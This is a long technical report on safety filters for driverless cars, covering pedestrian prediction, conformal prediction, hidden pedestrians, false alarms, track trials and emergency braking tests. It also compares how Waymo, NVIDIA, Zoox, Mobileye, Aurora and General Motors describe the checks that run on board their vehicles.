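Bansal and colleagues tested the check on lidar recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's cars, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none were real, attributing 153 to labels larger than the object and 10 to a vehicle that the check had detected in two pieces. That is strong evidence for a simple method, although the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves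 and fog would shorten the lidar's range. The theorem also covers less than the test, since it rules out collisions with stationary obstacles, and by extension with those moving away, but not with a pedestrian who walks into the car's path.

A second check still has to be tested alongside the first. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because one failure can disable several of them. Checks that tend to fail together can still be worth having. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Hatton which found that several versions of a program can improve reliability without being independent. A 9-fold gain in reliability is still large, but a developer who claimed a 100-fold gain would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about 11.

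### People who change direction

Even a pedestrian whom the software detects perfectly may suddenly step off the kerb or turn back halfway across.

A filter can allow for every possible movement, but on an ordinary high street this worst-case assumption produces the freezing robot problem. A car travelling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph), with a latency of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², needs 1.73 seconds to stop. In that time a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.6 metres, so the filter must assume that anyone within 2.6 metres of the car's path could step into it before the car stops. To pass a person standing one metre from its path, the car would have to be able to stop in 0.67 seconds, which limits it to about 6 mph. If that person might run at 3 m/s, the limit falls to about half a mile an hour.

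The alternative is to plan for what people will probably do. *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a monitor that considers three possible destinations for each pedestrian, one across the vehicle's path and one in each direction along it. The monitor estimates which is most likely from the person's movements so far, predicts a route there, and checks whether the vehicle could come too close. If a pedestrian seems to be walking along the pavement, the vehicle can therefore proceed. But the monitor checks only the predicted route, and the person may be about to take a different one.

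Some filters move between these two approaches during the drive. Hsu and colleagues describe a method in which the robot tracks its confidence in its model of human behaviour. When a person moves in a way the model did not predict, that confidence drops and the robot allows for a wider range of movements. This works well when someone behaves oddly for several seconds, but one sudden step may be over before the filter has adjusted. Hsu and colleagues say that such adaptive filters usually can no longer guarantee safety for all future time unless designers add further assumptions about people.

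### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, offers a guarantee between these extremes. It puts a margin around each forecast, wide enough to contain the person's true position with a chosen probability.

Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 pedestrians and wants a 95% guarantee. The prediction software forecasts each pedestrian's position two seconds ahead, and the engineer measures how far each forecast was from the actual position. The engineer then takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 0.8 metres. From then on, the car stays at least 0.8 metres from each forecast position.

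The reasoning is simple. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th. In general, for K recorded errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the radius C is the error whose rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, and

P(new error ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

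The guarantee requires the recordings and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. It does not depend on how people walk or how good the software is, although poor forecasts produce large circles.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. They allowed a 5% chance of failure and divided it among 30 time steps, because a plan is safe only if the forecasts hold at every step. In 100 test runs, the car broke its safety distance once, while the theorem allowed for about five. But the tested controller was looser than the one in the theorem. The researchers calculated the circles for half the length of each run, used the smallest radius they found for each forecast length, and let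 the planner relax the safety distance when it found no other solution. The result therefore shows that the method worked in that simulation, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

A 5% limit would also be far too high for a real street. It would allow an average of one violation every ten minutes over repeated 30-second runs. Popov and colleagues say that matching the average human driver in Germany requires fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. A violation of the safety distance need not be an accident, but a designer who wanted violations to be that rare could permit a probability of only one in 12 million for each 30-second run. The method would then need at least 12 million recordings, or 30 times as many if the designer divided the risk among 30 steps.

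A greater difficulty is that the car affects what people do. Lindemann and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which they consider roughly true if the car drives conservatively. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show where this assumption fails. People crossing in front of a slow car behave differently from people in front of an accelerating one, so recordings of the first group give no guarantee for the second. The circles determine how the car drives, which changes how people walk, which in turn changes how large the circles should be.

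One proposed way to account for people reacting to the car is to change its driving in small steps. The designer starts with a very cautious radius, such as 2 metres, records how people respond, and calculates a smaller one. Before the car uses a new plan, the designer adds a margin to cover the largest change the plan could cause in people's movements. The guarantee then holds at each step if the first plan was safe and small changes in the car's behaviour cause only proportionately small changes in people's movements. The second condition seems doubtful for a pedestrian at the kerb, because a slight change in the car's speed could decide whether they cross or wait.

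People also behave differently in heavy traffic or poor visibility, whatever the car does. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measure a condition such as traffic density during the drive, generate artificial pedestrian data to match it, and enlarge the circles to allow for errors in those data. This restores a guarantee if the car can measure the change and the designer has bounded its size. The guarantee might not cover a school letting out early, because the car might be unable to measure that change and the designer might not have bounded it.

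*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes another version of the filter, which switches to its backup sooner after its safety estimates have proved too optimistic. The theorem limits how often the estimates are too optimistic in the long run, which the paper calls a soft guarantee. With a limit of 1%, they could be too optimistic for an average of 6 seconds in every 10 minutes, and several of those seconds could come together at one crossing before the filter adapts. The theorem also does not show that the backup is safe.

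### A child behind a parked van

A forecast needs someone to observe. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van and enters the car's path 0.5 seconds after becoming visible, much as a child did in front of a driverless taxi in Santa Monica in January 2026. With a latency of 0.3 seconds, the car has 0.2 seconds left for braking. At 7 m/s², that takes 1.4 m/s off its speed. The car can therefore protect the child fully only if it was travelling at 1.4 m/s or less, which is walking pace:

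highest fully safe speed = braking × (warning time − latency)

This limit is for the worst position, where the front of the car reaches the child's line just as the child enters the car's path. If the child comes out further ahead, the car has some distance to stop in, and a higher speed can be safe. But a child could appear anywhere along a row of parked vans. The table shows the limit for each warning time, and how fast a car that started at 25 mph would still be going when the child enters its path.

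| Time from becoming visible to entering the path | Highest fully safe speed | Speed left if the car was doing 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.4 m/s (3 mph) | 22 mph |
| 1.0 s | 4.9 m/s (11 mph) | 14 mph |
| 1.5 s | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) | 6 mph |
| 2.0 s | 11.9 m/s (27 mph) | 0 |

As with stopping distance, slowing down helps more than faster computing. With a half-second warning, cutting the latency to 0.1 seconds would raise the safe speed only from 3 to 6 mph, whereas driving at 15 mph would reduce the speed at which the car hits the child from 22 to 12 mph. Keeping farther from the vans also helps. If the child runs at 3 m/s, another metre of clearance adds a third of a second to the warning and raises the safe speed to about 8 mph.

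Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot is safe if it can always stop within the space it has confirmed to be free, but the proof assumes that the surroundings don't move. It would keep a car from hitting a wall around a bend, but not from hitting a child who runs into space that was free a moment ago.

For moving people, Koschi and Althoff's filter treats hidden areas as if someone might be there. It calculates where such a person could go, given the road layout and the traffic rules, and keeps the car out of reach. A controller that researchers tried on a Volvo with simulated pedestrians accounts for a similar problem, which IEEE illustrates with people hidden behind the corner of a building. Zhang and Fisac's method also considers what the car will be able to detect later. It accepts a plan if the car would detect any hidden person in time to avoid them, which can favour a route with a better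 view.

These methods protect people at a blind corner, where the car can slow down for a few metres. A street lined with parked cars has a possible hiding place every few metres. If the filter assumes a running child in each of them, the car never gets above walking pace. If it assumes that people rarely run out, the guarantee no longer covers a child who does. Hsu and colleagues mention a later method that uses a learned model to estimate whether someone is hidden. It handles more complicated scenes but has no guarantee.

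### False interventions

All the precautions described so far make a filter intervene more often, and some of those interventions will be mistakes. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 15 mph, and its filters check each car's plan 10 times a second. That comes to about 267,000 hours of driving and 9.6 billion checks a week. If one check in 10 million produces a false alarm, the fleet makes about 960 needless interventions a week, or about one every 4,200 miles.

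The planner in the earlier example, with one unsafe plan in 10,000 hours, would produce about 27 unsafe plans in the same week. Even if the filter caught all of them, 97% of its interventions would be needless. An engineer reviewing the interventions would mostly see cars braking for steam or plastic bags. Passengers would complain about the needless braking, which might not show up in the fleet's safety figures.

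A false alarm matters more the longer it lasts. Full braking for a tenth of a second slows the car by only 0.7 m/s, but a false detection that persists for a second could bring a slow car almost to a halt in front of the traffic behind. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the filter wait. If it acts only after three consecutive checks agree, it will ignore most momentary errors but respond 0.2 seconds later. In the example of the child behind the van, the car had only 0.2 seconds to brake, so with this delay it would reach the child at full speed. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a one-second delay of this kind.

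Designers can also make the filter less sensitive by reducing its allowance for sensing errors. In Du and colleagues' system, pedestrian positions could be wrong by up to half a metre. Allowing for less than that would cause fewer false alarms but weaken the guarantee. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) adds that no single threshold separates harmless errors in position or speed from dangerous ones, because how dangerous an error is depends on the situation.

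The choice of voting rule involves the same compromise. Under the permissive rule that Nagao and Machida describe, the system accepts an object if any detector reports it. This minimizes misses but also accepts every detector's false alarms, so two detectors with separate errors could turn 960 needless interventions into 1,920. Requiring all detectors to agree would prevent most of these interventions, but the system would also ignore any pedestrian whom one detector missed.

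*Perception Simplex* shows how these pressures can affect even a carefully proved filter. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that make the check tolerable on the road by filtering out noise and reducing false detections. The check also gives up control as soon as the main software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and that their check cannot tell which is worse. The same rule would leave a pedestrian's safety to the planner once the main software had detected them.

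One way to reduce the pressure is for a barrier filter to begin with gentle braking, which disturbs the passengers little if the alarm is false and gains some distance if it is real. This works only when the warning comes early, so it does not help the child behind the van.

### Harms that a collision check cannot express

Every filter so far compares the car's planned path with the positions of other people and objects, and some dangerous actions pass that test. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children off, because a child may step into the road unexpectedly. If the road beside the bus is empty, a plan to drive past it involves no predicted collision, so the filter allows it. Driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses in Austin, and these filters would not have stopped them.

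Tsai and Hariri tested this kind of gap in simulation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). They gave a car faulty instructions that made it enter a restricted zone, skip a required checkpoint or run short of its time or fuel budget. Three monitors that checked only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that also checked the instructions against the rules detected faults in 59% of runs, and the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted zone fell from 31% to 15%. Checking the rules helped, but it still let through many violations, even though the simulation gave the monitor the location of every restricted zone. On a street, the car would first have to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, so applying the rule would also depend on perception. Designers would also have to think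 of each rule in advance.

Most of the proofs also leave out moving off after a crash, because they treat a stopped car as safe and end there. But a person may be lying under the car or beside a wheel. If the road ahead is clear, a plan to pull over to the kerb passes the collision check, and the car can drag or run over the person, as a robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023. The barrier formula doesn't prevent this, because it measures the distance to an obstacle in front of the car.

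Sensors are also poor at detecting someone in that position. The lidar check in *Perception Simplex* cannot cover the area between the car and the point where its lowest beam meets the ground, so Bansal and colleagues excluded 5,194 of the 98,224 labelled objects in their recordings before counting misses. Their 40 mph limit is based on an object 0.75 metres tall. A person lying in the road is much lower, so the check would be certain to detect them only at a shorter distance.

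Engineers can address part of this by having the filter treat a person the sensors have lost as still in front of the bumper until the car detects them somewhere else. Hsu and colleagues describe an analysis by Laine and others that allows for losing track of a person in this way. *Physical AI* also treats starting again as a separate decision, in which the machine must check that the area is clear before it moves. After a crash, a car's sensors may be unable to confirm that, and the car would then have to stay where it is until a person has checked the area.

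## Tests in simulation, on test tracks and in prototype cars

Only experiments can show how well a filter works with real brakes, wet roads and imperfect sensors, but they cannot easily show that a car is safer than a human driver. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, calculates that 1,000 test cars running day and night would need about 12 years to demonstrate a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. The tests below measure narrower things, such as whether the filter finishes its calculation in time and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

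### The Munich trials

Pek and Althoff's predictive filter, which attaches a stored emergency manoeuvre to every plan, was being tested on a track by August 2018. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes 127 runs over two days with a BMW 7-series on a closed site near Munich, at up to 15 m/s (34 mph) and in weather ranging from heavy rain to sunshine.

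Some runs used a planner that the researchers had deliberately made dangerous. It chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. In one run, the car accelerated to about 10 m/s. The filter let it continue for seven seconds, then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another run, at 13 m/s, the filter steered into the next lane, because at that speed the car could start a swerve later than it could start braking and still avoid a collision. Pek reports that the car followed only safe trajectories in every scenario, but describes just six runs in detail.

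In the pedestrian runs, a foam figure stood still beside the lane. The car's sensors detected it, and the software then gave it an invented walking speed of 1.5 m/s. The researchers also chose when it would supposedly step out, so that the car would have to swerve, which it did at about 12 m/s (27 mph). These runs are good evidence that a real car can follow an emergency trajectory. They provide little evidence about people who change direction, because the figure never actually moved.

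Pek replayed recordings of real traffic from the Munich area on a computer and paired the filter with three planners, one of which ignored everyone else on the road. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the filter stopped the car before the junction with all three planners, but braking peaked at 6 m/s² with the one that ignored traffic. In a second recording, a man looking at his phone walked off the pavement in front of the car. The filter normally assumes that pedestrians won't cross illegally in front of a car, so the researchers removed that assumption by hand before he stepped out. With all three planners, the filter then kept the car from hitting him. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove the assumption in future.

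Pek also measured how often the filter would intervene in ordinary driving. A person drove a 17-kilometre route four times, and the filter later checked the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and pedal positions as the plan for the next six seconds. In the 21-minute drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, and Pek examined each failure.

| Why the check failed | Failed checks | Pek's verdict |
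|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Justified |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The filter had no right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| The optimisation program failed for unknown reasons | 14 | False alarm |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | False alarm |

That is one false alarm in every 114 checks. The fleet in the earlier example, which made 960 needless interventions a week, had one in 10 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because failed checks come in clusters and a driver's pedal position at one moment is a crude substitute for a plan. But some of the false alarms would have been unpleasant. When a car ahead turned into a parking area that was missing from the map, the filter would have slowed the BMW from 30 to 20 mph in 1.75 seconds.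 Most of the causes look fixable, especially the missing right-of-way rules. Pek counts no missed dangers, but that is true by definition, because a situation counted as dangerous only if it broke the filter's own rules.

### Late plans and road edges

A planner that stops responding is also dangerous, even if its last plan was good. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) built a supervisor that runs on its own small processor and reports a fault if no new trajectory arrives within a set time. It also checks whether the car could physically follow each trajectory it receives, given the limits on acceleration and turning.

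The researchers sent the small processor prerecorded trajectories in three runs of 10,000, and each check took about 1.1 milliseconds. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 on the small processor. The small processor was the better choice despite its slower average, because a safety check has to meet its deadline every time.

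The supervisor also detected artificial gaps between the trajectories, but it could only log a warning because it has no backup manoeuvre yet. It doesn't check for collisions either, so it would accept a trajectory that hit a pedestrian if the trajectory was smooth and arrived on time.

Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, tested a barrier filter that keeps a car inside road edges of any shape. They deliberately left a driving model half trained and ran it in simulation five times on each of four maps, for 30 seconds per run. The simulated car hit the road edge between 7 and 29 times per run without the filter, depending on the map, and never with it. Each check took less than 25 milliseconds.

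The result covers ten minutes of simulated driving with no other road users. Xu and colleagues warn that where a road narrows suddenly, the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution, especially if the limits on braking and steering are tight. Their own simulation used loose limits, with 16-centimetre-long cars that could brake at 40 m/s², compared with 7 m/s² for the full-size car in the earlier examples.

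### Filtering a planner or training it

Developers can also apply a filter's constraints while training the planner, so that it seldom produces an action the filter would reject. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did this for cars at a simulated junction, penalising each action according to how far it broke a barrier condition. For comparison, they trained other models with simpler penalties, either for getting too close to another car or for a short time to collision.

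They then calculated how much a barrier filter would have corrected each model, without applying the corrections. On their measure, the best barrier-trained model needed a correction of 1.3%, compared with 1.9% for the best model trained on time to collision and 10.0% for the best one trained on distance. The first two results are close, but the barrier penalty had a clearer advantage in needing less tuning. The cars' score rose by one point for each car that got through the junction and fell by one for each collision, with a deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all the settings tried, barrier training scored 7.2, while the other two methods scored below zero. The filter would still have had to make some corrections, and the conditions were easy for it because the cars shared their positions and there were no pedestrians.

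In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly, although none of their tasks involved a car. The learning programs had to balance a pole on a cart, regulate blood glucose, fly a small drone and steer a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives the average number of safety violations over five repetitions.

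| Method | Pole | Glucose | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Training with safety penalties | 19 | 20 | 8,391 | 2,082 |
| Training with a limit on violations | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Simplex filter | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Gradual blend with a backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training against constraints did badly here, partly because a program has to violate some constraints before it can learn from doing so. The Simplex filter did far better. The four-legged robot had about nine times as many violations with the barrier filter as with no protection. At least one condition of that filter's guarantee must have failed, perhaps because the optimisation problem had no solution. Cao and colleagues attribute the filters' weaker results on the harder tasks to frequent, abrupt interventions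 that disrupted learning.

Their own method, in the last row, blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is zero when the machine is well inside the safe region and rises to one at its edge. If a learned driving model's command were to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the backup's were to brake at 6 m/s², a weight of 0.25 would hold the speed steady, and a weight of 0.5 would brake gently at 2 m/s². The blend also helps the program learn. After a hard switch to the backup, the machine does the same thing whatever the program proposed, so training cannot show which proposals were less bad.

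The method also worked on a real cart and pole. But it needs a verified backup and a good model of the machine, and a street full of pedestrians is much harder than any of the four tasks. The researchers say that moving obstacles may require the backup or the safe region to adapt during operation.

### A prototype designed around common crashes

*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a car built to handle four types of crash. In the German crash records the team used, these four types accounted for 75% of the 1,541 pedestrians killed or seriously injured. The team included the Dutch research organisation TNO and the supplier Bosch. In normal driving, the car steers itself while a person works the pedals. When it predicts a collision, it compares the estimated risks of emergency stops, swerves and continuing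 as before, and takes the action with the lowest risk. It swerves only within its lane.

When a pedestrian appears late, the car has only a few noisy measurements for predicting where the person will go. The researchers tested two prediction models on 40,930 pedestrian tracks recorded by Waymo, adding noise like that measured in their own car. For forecasts 1.1 seconds ahead, the noise made a standard model's error more than five times as large, but increased the error of a model designed to tolerate noise by only 65%. On clean data, the noise-tolerant model was less accurate than the standard one over short and medium periods.

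On the track, a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform crossed from behind an obstruction at 1.67 m/s while the car approached at 13.8 m/s (31 mph). With the obstruction 3.65 metres from the road, the dummy was in view for about 2.2 seconds before it reached the road's edge. The right response was to brake, and the car avoided the dummy by braking in 64.7% of runs. With the obstruction only 1.25 metres from the road, the dummy was in view for 0.75 seconds, which was too little time for the car to stop. The car avoided it by steering in 88.2% of runs. These percentages match 11 and 15 successes out of 17, so they may be based on few runs.

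The team also tested braking and steering separately. Braking worked better when the dummy was visible early, and steering worked better with 1.5 metres between the obstruction and the lane. At 1 metre, only one run avoided the dummy, and it used steering. This agrees with the earlier calculation for a child behind a parked van. When the car still hit the dummy, braking always reduced the impact speed, and steering always turned a frontal collision into one with the side of the car, which may do less harm.

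When the dummy passed just in front of the car but was not on a collision course, the car still made an emergency manoeuvre in half the runs. Tolksdorf and colleagues had tuned it to be cautious and expected this. So many false alarms would be hard to accept on a busy street, where people often pass close to cars. The car estimated the risk of a collision only if a single predicted path led to one. In simulations, removing this first check made the car's decisions much more reliable when the prediction was uncertain.

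### Automatic emergency braking

The most widely sold safety filter is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Track tests of AEB use much the same equipment as the tests of the prototype. A soft dummy rides on a low platform that times its movement to the approaching car, so every run leads to the same point of impact.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, tests them with adult, child and cyclist dummies. Some dummies cross the road and others move along it, and in one test a child runs out from behind parked cars. Some tests are done in the dark. Cars earn points for avoiding the dummy or hitting it more slowly. Since January 2026 the rating has had four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. AEB counts towards crash avoidance.

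In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2024, is a pass-or-fail rule that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new cars and light trucks. The system must work for pedestrians when the car is traveling at up to about 45 mph, and in the tests the car must not touch the dummy. Adult dummies are used in daylight and in darkness, but the test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars is done only in daylight. The standard has no cyclist test. The 2024 text gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, and their trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025.

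The standard also tests for false alarms by having the car drive over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles. Neither test includes a pedestrian who passes close by without being in danger, a situation the prototype got wrong half the time.

Darkness has been the main weakness of AEB. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four saloon cars at 20 mph. The cars avoided an adult dummy crossing in daylight in 40% of runs and hit a child dummy that darted out from between parked cars in 89%. At night the systems were ineffective. Those cars are now old, but crash records show a similar pattern. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, found that vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. There was no measurable difference on unlit roads at night or when the vehicle was turning.

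### Who the detectors miss

Clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians can make AEB less effective. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reported night tests of three cars at 25 mph with a dummy in dark or reflective clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in 84% and 88% of runs, and reflective strips made these cars less likely to slow down. The third car avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the problem lies in particular systems rather than in AEB itself.

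Detection software also misses some people more often than others. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate for pedestrians with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the gap. In 2023, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight later detectors and found a gap of 7.5 points. The two studies used different images, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the problem is growing. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a revised version of the 2023 study, emphasizes age because the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

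These were research detectors that used only camera images. A robotaxi with lidar has a second way to detect people, which depends less on how they look to a camera. Lidar may do less to close the detection gap for children, because they are smaller targets for any sensor and parked cars hide them more easily.

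## How developers say their vehicles check themselves

Pek could examine each failed check from a 21-minute drive because the researchers had kept the recordings. Companies that put cars on public roads describe their filters in blog posts, interviews, slides and job advertisements, and rarely give any counts. Their descriptions are more useful for judging how far the filter relies on the same perception software as the planner.

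### Waymo's validation layer

Every trajectory that a Waymo car plans has to pass a check by a second piece of onboard software, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls an independent validation layer. The layer tests each plan against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Because it checks traffic law, it could prevent a car from passing a stopped school bus, which a pure collision check would allow.

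Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Engineers can verify code that calculates whether a car can stop within 12 metres. But deciding whether a police officer's wave overrides a red light requires interpretation, and probably a learned model. Engineers can only test such a model on examples, and they must retest it after retraining, as they do with the planner. Waymo does not state which parts of the layer are learned, or what the car does after the layer rejects a plan.

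The word "independent" also needs care. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, written when the fleet had driven little more than half as far, describes the company's main AI model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and other learned descriptions of the scene. Another interprets unusual sights, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and also produces signals for validating them.

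So the layer is separate from the software that proposes the plan, but at least some of its information comes from the same model. The layer can reject a plan that steers too close to a pedestrian the model has detected, but it may have no basis for rejecting the plan if the model has missed the pedestrian. It may have another source of information, but Waymo does not describe one. The more errors the layer shares with the planner, the less protection it adds, and Waymo has not published what proportion of errors they share.

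Waymo tests its driving software with a simulator and a Critic, a program that searches driving records for bad behaviour. It builds all three from the same underlying model. Waymo says a good Critic keeps the driving software from "grading its own homework", but if the underlying model represents some kind of pedestrian poorly, all three could have the same weakness.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA, which supplies carmakers with chips and driving software, describes a design in which two driving programs, or stacks, run in the same car. One is built around Alpamayo, an end-to-end model, and the other is a classical stack with its own safety-certified perception and planning.

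Two of the company's executives have given different explanations of how the car chooses between them. At a trade show in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns control to the classical stack when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026). In March, Ralf Herrtwich, who works on the company's automotive software, told the trade newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack filters the trajectories the learned model proposes. He said the classical stack would never have generated many of those trajectories itself, but it can check whether they are safe.

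The difference matters when the learned model is confident and wrong. If it misses a child at the kerb and plans to carry on, Huang's rule leaves it in control because its confidence hasn't dropped. Under Herrtwich's rule, the classical stack can reject the plan if its own perception has detected the child. Huang's rule works better in an unfamiliar scene that neither stack can interpret, provided the learned model's confidence drops. A car could use both rules, but it is unclear from NVIDIA's public descriptions whether its system does.

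NVIDIA's first production car with this software, a Mercedes-Benz, offers what the company calls Level 2++ driving, which is still driver support. Herrtwich says the AI needs no fundamental change for driverless use, but the system must keep working after a fault.

The classical stack has its own separate perception, which is an improvement over NVIDIA's earlier filter, the Safety Force Field. Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, called that filter an "independent supervisor" that could veto and correct the main system. Yet NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* explains that the filter started from the vehicle's own understanding of its surroundings. Although it was independent of the planner, it shared the planner's mistakes about who was on the road.

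### Checks with separate perception

Zoox runs robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals. In an account republished by CleanTechnica as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company says an extra collision check uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether a planned trajectory is safe or the check should intervene. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the system runs in parallel with the main software and looks for imminent collisions along the car's intended path. It takes raw data from the vehicle's sensors and combines geometric methods with deep learning.

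Like the lidar check in *Perception Simplex*, the geometric part may detect an obstacle that the main software fails to recognise. But the two systems appear to share sensors, so a dirty lens or a parked van could hide an obstacle from both. *Perception collision avoidance*, a patent with the same title as a Zoox application, describes a possible design, though not necessarily the one in Zoox's cars. In that design, the second system takes over when it rates a collision as highly certain, which should reduce needless braking but can delay its response. It may also exchange information with the first system, so a mistake in that information can affect both.

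Camera, radar and lidar systems can vote on whether to brake, because the answer is yes or no, but voting doesn't work for locating the lane, since all three may give slightly different answers. Mobileye's approach, described by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, replaces the vote with three roles. A Primary system makes a prediction, a Guardian checks whether it is valid, and a Fallback makes its own prediction, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the first.

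They state a theorem that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². It works because any failure needs two mistakes. Either the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, or the Guardian rejects the Primary, rightly or wrongly, and the Fallback is wrong. Adding up the cases gives

combined error = 3ε² − 2ε³

If each system independently fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails about three times in a million. If the Guardian makes the same mistake in a tenth of the Primary's failures, those cases alone add 100 failures in a million, and the gain over a single system drops from over 300-fold to about 10-fold. Mobileye tries to keep errors separate by using different sensors and algorithms, which should help with glare or a badly trained detector but helps less when a parked van hides a child from every sensor.

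The three roles are also meant to limit false interventions. If any one of three sensors can order the car to brake, needless braking becomes three times as likely, according to DVN's *Mobileye CEO Presentation* (2025). Mobileye also builds in RSS, its formal model of safe distances, so that the car doesn't have to learn those rules from data.

### Rules around a learned planner

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, builds some of its rules into the driving software itself. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, distinguishes parts of the traffic code that allow no exceptions from situations that call for judgement. The truck must stop at a red light, so engineers encode that as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. No simple rule can determine whether a driver who slows slightly is making room for the truck, so the software learns such judgements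 from expert drivers. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes the structure as a Proposer-Ranker, which first generates a broad set of possible behaviours.

Invariants are easiest to write where the law is definite. A rule about red lights protects people on a crossing when the truck's signal is red, but it doesn't help predict whether someone at the kerb is about to step out. Aurora has to leave that judgement to the learned part of its system.

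General Motors is the most open about what its planner and its checks can share. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes guardrails that test trajectories directly against physics, drivable space and safety margins. The perception software produces a map and tracks of moving objects, which both the trajectory generator and the guardrails can use. This makes the system easier to inspect, because an engineer can see the list of objects the guardrails used. But if a pedestrian is missing from that list, both the trajectory generator and the guardrails will miss that person, unless the guardrails have another source of information.

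### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In August 2026, Waymo publicly rejected relying on a single network to drive its cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said Waymo had found that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or make confident errors, and that a car cannot go back and try again after one. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach.

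Thirumalai's statement is more credible because Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. But Waymo has not released the tests that support the statement, so outsiders cannot tell how large the networks were or how they failed. Axios points out that Waymo would also benefit if regulators adopted a standard it already meets.

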